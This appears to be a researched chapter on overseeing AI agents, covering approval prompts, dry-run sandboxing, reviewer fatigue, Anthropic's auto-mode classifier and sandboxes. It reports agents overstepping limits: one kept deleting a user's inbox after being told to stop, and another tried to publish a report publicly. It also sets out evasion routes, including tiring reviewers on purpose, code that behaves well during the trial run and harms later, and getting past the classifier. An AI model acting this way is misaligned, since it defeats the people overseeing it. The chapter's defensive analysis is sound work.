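No technique helps if the screen doesn't show the harm. The approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues designed repeats the user's original restriction word for word, names the exact action, states the combined result of that action and the earlier steps, and links that statement to the recorded events behind it. The prompt cut the typical decision time to 33 seconds, from 39 with a full log of the same facts. The estimated fall in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. An incorrect summary could also mislead people, but the experiment didn't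 test this.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) find out what an agent's command does by running it before anyone approves it. Their tool, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and lists what changed. An approver compares the changes with the user's request. If the approver objects, Caper restores the snapshot. Seeing the changes is useful because the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

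The approver in their experiments was a language model. They gave it 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, and a harmless version of each with the same request and command.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
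| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the approver prevented harm largely by blocking most commands, whether they were dangerous or not. A person who reads only the command has the same problem, so a list of effects would probably help them too, but Wu and colleagues did not test human reviewers. They also did not test attackers who knew about Caper, who could write a program that behaves well during the trial run and does its damage later.

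### Rationing a reviewer's attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as a budget that each request uses up. In the model, the probability that a reviewer stops a harmful action is

**r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

where *n* is the number of requests reviewed so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 requests, stops half of the harmful actions by the 50th, and stops a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 mostly difficult agent actions, using an automatic guard to choose which ones went to the reviewer.

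| Requests before the reviewer tires | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review was worse than sending about two thirds of them. The simulation also suggests that an attacker could tire a reviewer deliberately. A dangerous action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time when the guard sent most routine actions for review, but never when the guard sent about a quarter of them.

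These results follow from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed. Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start. An organisation can estimate its own curve by planting errors early and late in a shift.

### Adding random cases to the exception queue

When harmful actions never reach a human reviewer, sending people more of the cases the system is unsure about may help only a little. Yan tested this on software that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, so that a user's rules apply to them. The software let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped. Sending its low-confidence results to a person reduced that share only to 11%, because most of the mistakes were high-confidence results. Unnecessary prompts rose from 4% to 7%.

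Reviewing random cases can reveal mistakes that an AI system made confidently. In the bank's exception handling, the specialist receives 50 flagged actions a week, 5 of them harmful. The other 950 actions include 15 harmful ones. Adding 50 random actions from those 950 would show the specialist, on average, less than one more harmful action a week, raising the share of harmful actions reviewed only from 25% to about 29%.

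The larger benefit is that the bank learns what kinds of harmful action it has been missing. Over ten weeks, the random cases would contain about eight harmful actions, and a specialist who recognises 80% would find about six. In the earlier example, 9 of the 15 missed actions were large transfers that looked normal, so about four of those six would be too. That would give the bank a reason to send the specialist every large transfer, the change that raised coverage to 70%.

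This remedy is supported by arithmetic rather than by a trial. It also doubles the queue and lowers the share of harmful cases from 10% to about 6%, which could make the specialist less watchful. The bank shouldn't label the random cases, or the specialist may skim them.

A robotaxi company could show its remote staff recordings of randomly chosen junctions where the car didn't request help. On a large platform, a random sample of low-scoring posts would contain very few harmful ones, so it makes sense to sample more from widely viewed posts and from languages the classifier handles badly.

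### Power and time to act

Beck and colleagues' trial showed that people object less when objecting takes extra work. A bank can therefore let its clerk reject a transfer with one click and explain why afterwards.

Protection from managers matters too, as the Polish job centres showed. A bank could move reviewers out of the team whose targets depend on the agent's output, and let a refusal stand until someone senior gives written reasons for reversing it. The evidence for such protections comes from case histories, not trials. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that a person must be able not only to refuse an action but also to change the plan, cancel the agent's access and restore a safe state.

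Staffing is a matter of calculation. Rearranging the earlier formula for remote assistance gives the largest fleet that a team can support:

**vehicles = workers × share of time busy × 60 ÷ (requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request)**

Suppose 70 workers can be busy 80% of the time and each request takes a minute. They can support 6,720 cars that each send a request every two hours, but only 560 cars that each send one every ten minutes, as might happen in a power cut. A fixed ratio of workers to cars that is more than enough on a normal day could therefore be dangerously low during a power cut. A better rule would limit waiting time and require cars to leave the road when the company can't meet that limit.

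A delay before an irreversible step lets people intervene only if somebody checks during it. Wu and colleagues tested a system by Zhong and colleagues that shows a coding agent a summary of its file changes and lets the agent undo them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. On a second set of tasks, harm was about as common as with no approval at all, partly because nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it. Someone other than the agent has to check before the irreversible step. For example, a bank could hold large transfers for a day and notify the customer, who has the knowledge and motive to object. Wu and colleagues tested software, so their result doesn't show how well people would use such a delay.

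The system also needs a safe response when nobody answers. The bank's agent goes ahead after ten minutes without an answer, so one of the four harmful actions that the specialist acts on still gets through. Making the agent wait would raise the catch rate from 15% to 20%, but would also delay legitimate requests. Stopping isn't always safe either, as the robotaxis waiting at dark junctions in San Francisco showed. Designers have to choose a stopped state that stays safe for hours, even if many machines enter it at once.

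The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Software that withheld the delete function until she approved would have prevented the deletions, even if the agent didn't follow her instructions.

### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

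A repaired role can fail again if the work makes people worse at it. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired reviewer quickly approves a plan that sounds fluent and confident. If training treats that approval as success, later agents may produce plans that are even easier to skim, and reviewers will check them even less.

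The evidence includes research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, developers' accounts of losing concentration, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This makes the feedback loop plausible but doesn't establish it, because writing an essay with help is different from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure the share of errors a reviewer catches. A better test would follow reviewers for a year, plant errors throughout, and compare them with colleagues who do part of their work unaided.

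Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers and employers to share the burden that now falls mostly on users. They ask developers to:

- have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- add questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the user's mind
- group related actions into one review, and automate checks that need no judgement

They ask employers to:

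- schedule breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks
- have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI
- keep reviewing separate from jobs that benefit from approval, and remove output targets that discourage scrutiny
- watch for reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same, and plant known errors, with a missed error leading to a break or retraining

Trials of judging first have had mixed results. The paper recommends shifts, rotation and separate roles but reports no trials of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

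Separating roles would be a radical change for coding agents. A programmer who approves their own agent's commands also wants the task finished, and so benefits from approving them.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This difference explains why adapting would be harder, but doesn't show that it is impossible. The code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed approved more as they gained experience, which is discouraging unless the agents had also improved.

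### Replacing the clicks with a classifier

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by handing most approvals to software. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

According to Anthropic, actions that only read information, and edits inside the project folder, usually go ahead without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. This makes it harder for a persuasive agent or a malicious web page to influence the decision.

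The classifier works in two stages. In early tests, a quick filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. A slower stage then reconsidered the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The test included only 52 real actions that exceeded instructions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

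When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions manually again. If no user is available, the process ends. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would mistakenly block twenty actions in about 5,000 harmless ones, so a session that reaches the twenty-block limit probably deserves attention. But the user then faces the kind of prompt with which testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Repeated blocks may make the user more alert, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

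The case for the classifier rests largely on that comparison. If an agent proposed one such command a week, the classifier would let through about six a year and the average tester about 45. Anthropic also describes the classifier blocking an agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

A test that Anthropic commissioned provides little evidence about what the classifier adds. None of 720 attacks using hidden malicious instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but the success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed.

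Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about coding agents, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary-looking instructions lead the agent to run a malicious package. In March, he had also objected in principle to protections that rely on AI because they don't behave the same way every time, so he trusts fixed limits on files and network connections more. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reports that a security researcher got harmful code past the classifier, and concludes that agents at risk of attack need such limits.

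The experiment by Wu and colleagues supports the worry about harm hidden inside a program. With auto mode, 62.7% of their dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with Caper in the same agent, the figure fell to 6.9%. They ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, and they designed both the tasks and Caper, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product. The experiment does show a weakness in judging commands mainly by their text.

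For routine commands, the evidence favours the classifier over a user who clicks through prompts. It doesn't justify removing a careful reviewer from high-stakes work, and Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to critical infrastructure themselves.

### Are the people who set the rules still overseeing?

Under auto mode, people still decide what the classifier should block. Anthropic writes the fixed instructions and more than twenty default rules, and customers can add rules, exceptions and a list of systems they trust. It is debatable whether this counts as oversight or only as design, since engineers write every safety feature in the hope of preventing harm.

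Using a classifier can count as oversight if the people responsible keep examining what it lets through, can change or suspend it, and can show that their changes prevent harm. Apollo Research's work with Anthropic comes close to meeting these conditions. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Someone who accepts the default settings and never looks at the results doesn't come close to meeting them.

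Yan's trial shows that rule-setting can easily become oversight in name only. Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered. People who chose "never" might have rejected those actions at a prompt anyway, but their rules didn't depend on their attention at the time.

Rule-setters also can't give a hearing to a customer whose account the bank's agent has closed.

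### Narrowing what the system may do

Sometimes no human role can work. Harm may come faster than anyone can react, or reviewers may keep missing planted errors after every repair. The organisation can then limit the damage the system can do.

For coding agents, the usual method is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Willison has explored running the agent outside the sandbox and only the code it executes inside. A sandbox can limit an attack without detecting it, but it can't prevent damage to anything the agent is allowed to change. Anthropic points out that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new capability needs its own settings.

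The same approach works elsewhere. Waymo, for example, restricted freeway driving during a repair. A platform whose moderators can't keep up during a riot could stop automatically removing posts about the riot and show them to fewer people instead, though some harmful posts would stay visible.

The bank could block payments to new recipients and cap the agent's transfers at €200 a day from each account. If an auditor needed 20 days to notice a fault, no customer could lose more than €4,000 through those transfers, even if the clerk had approved every one without reading it.
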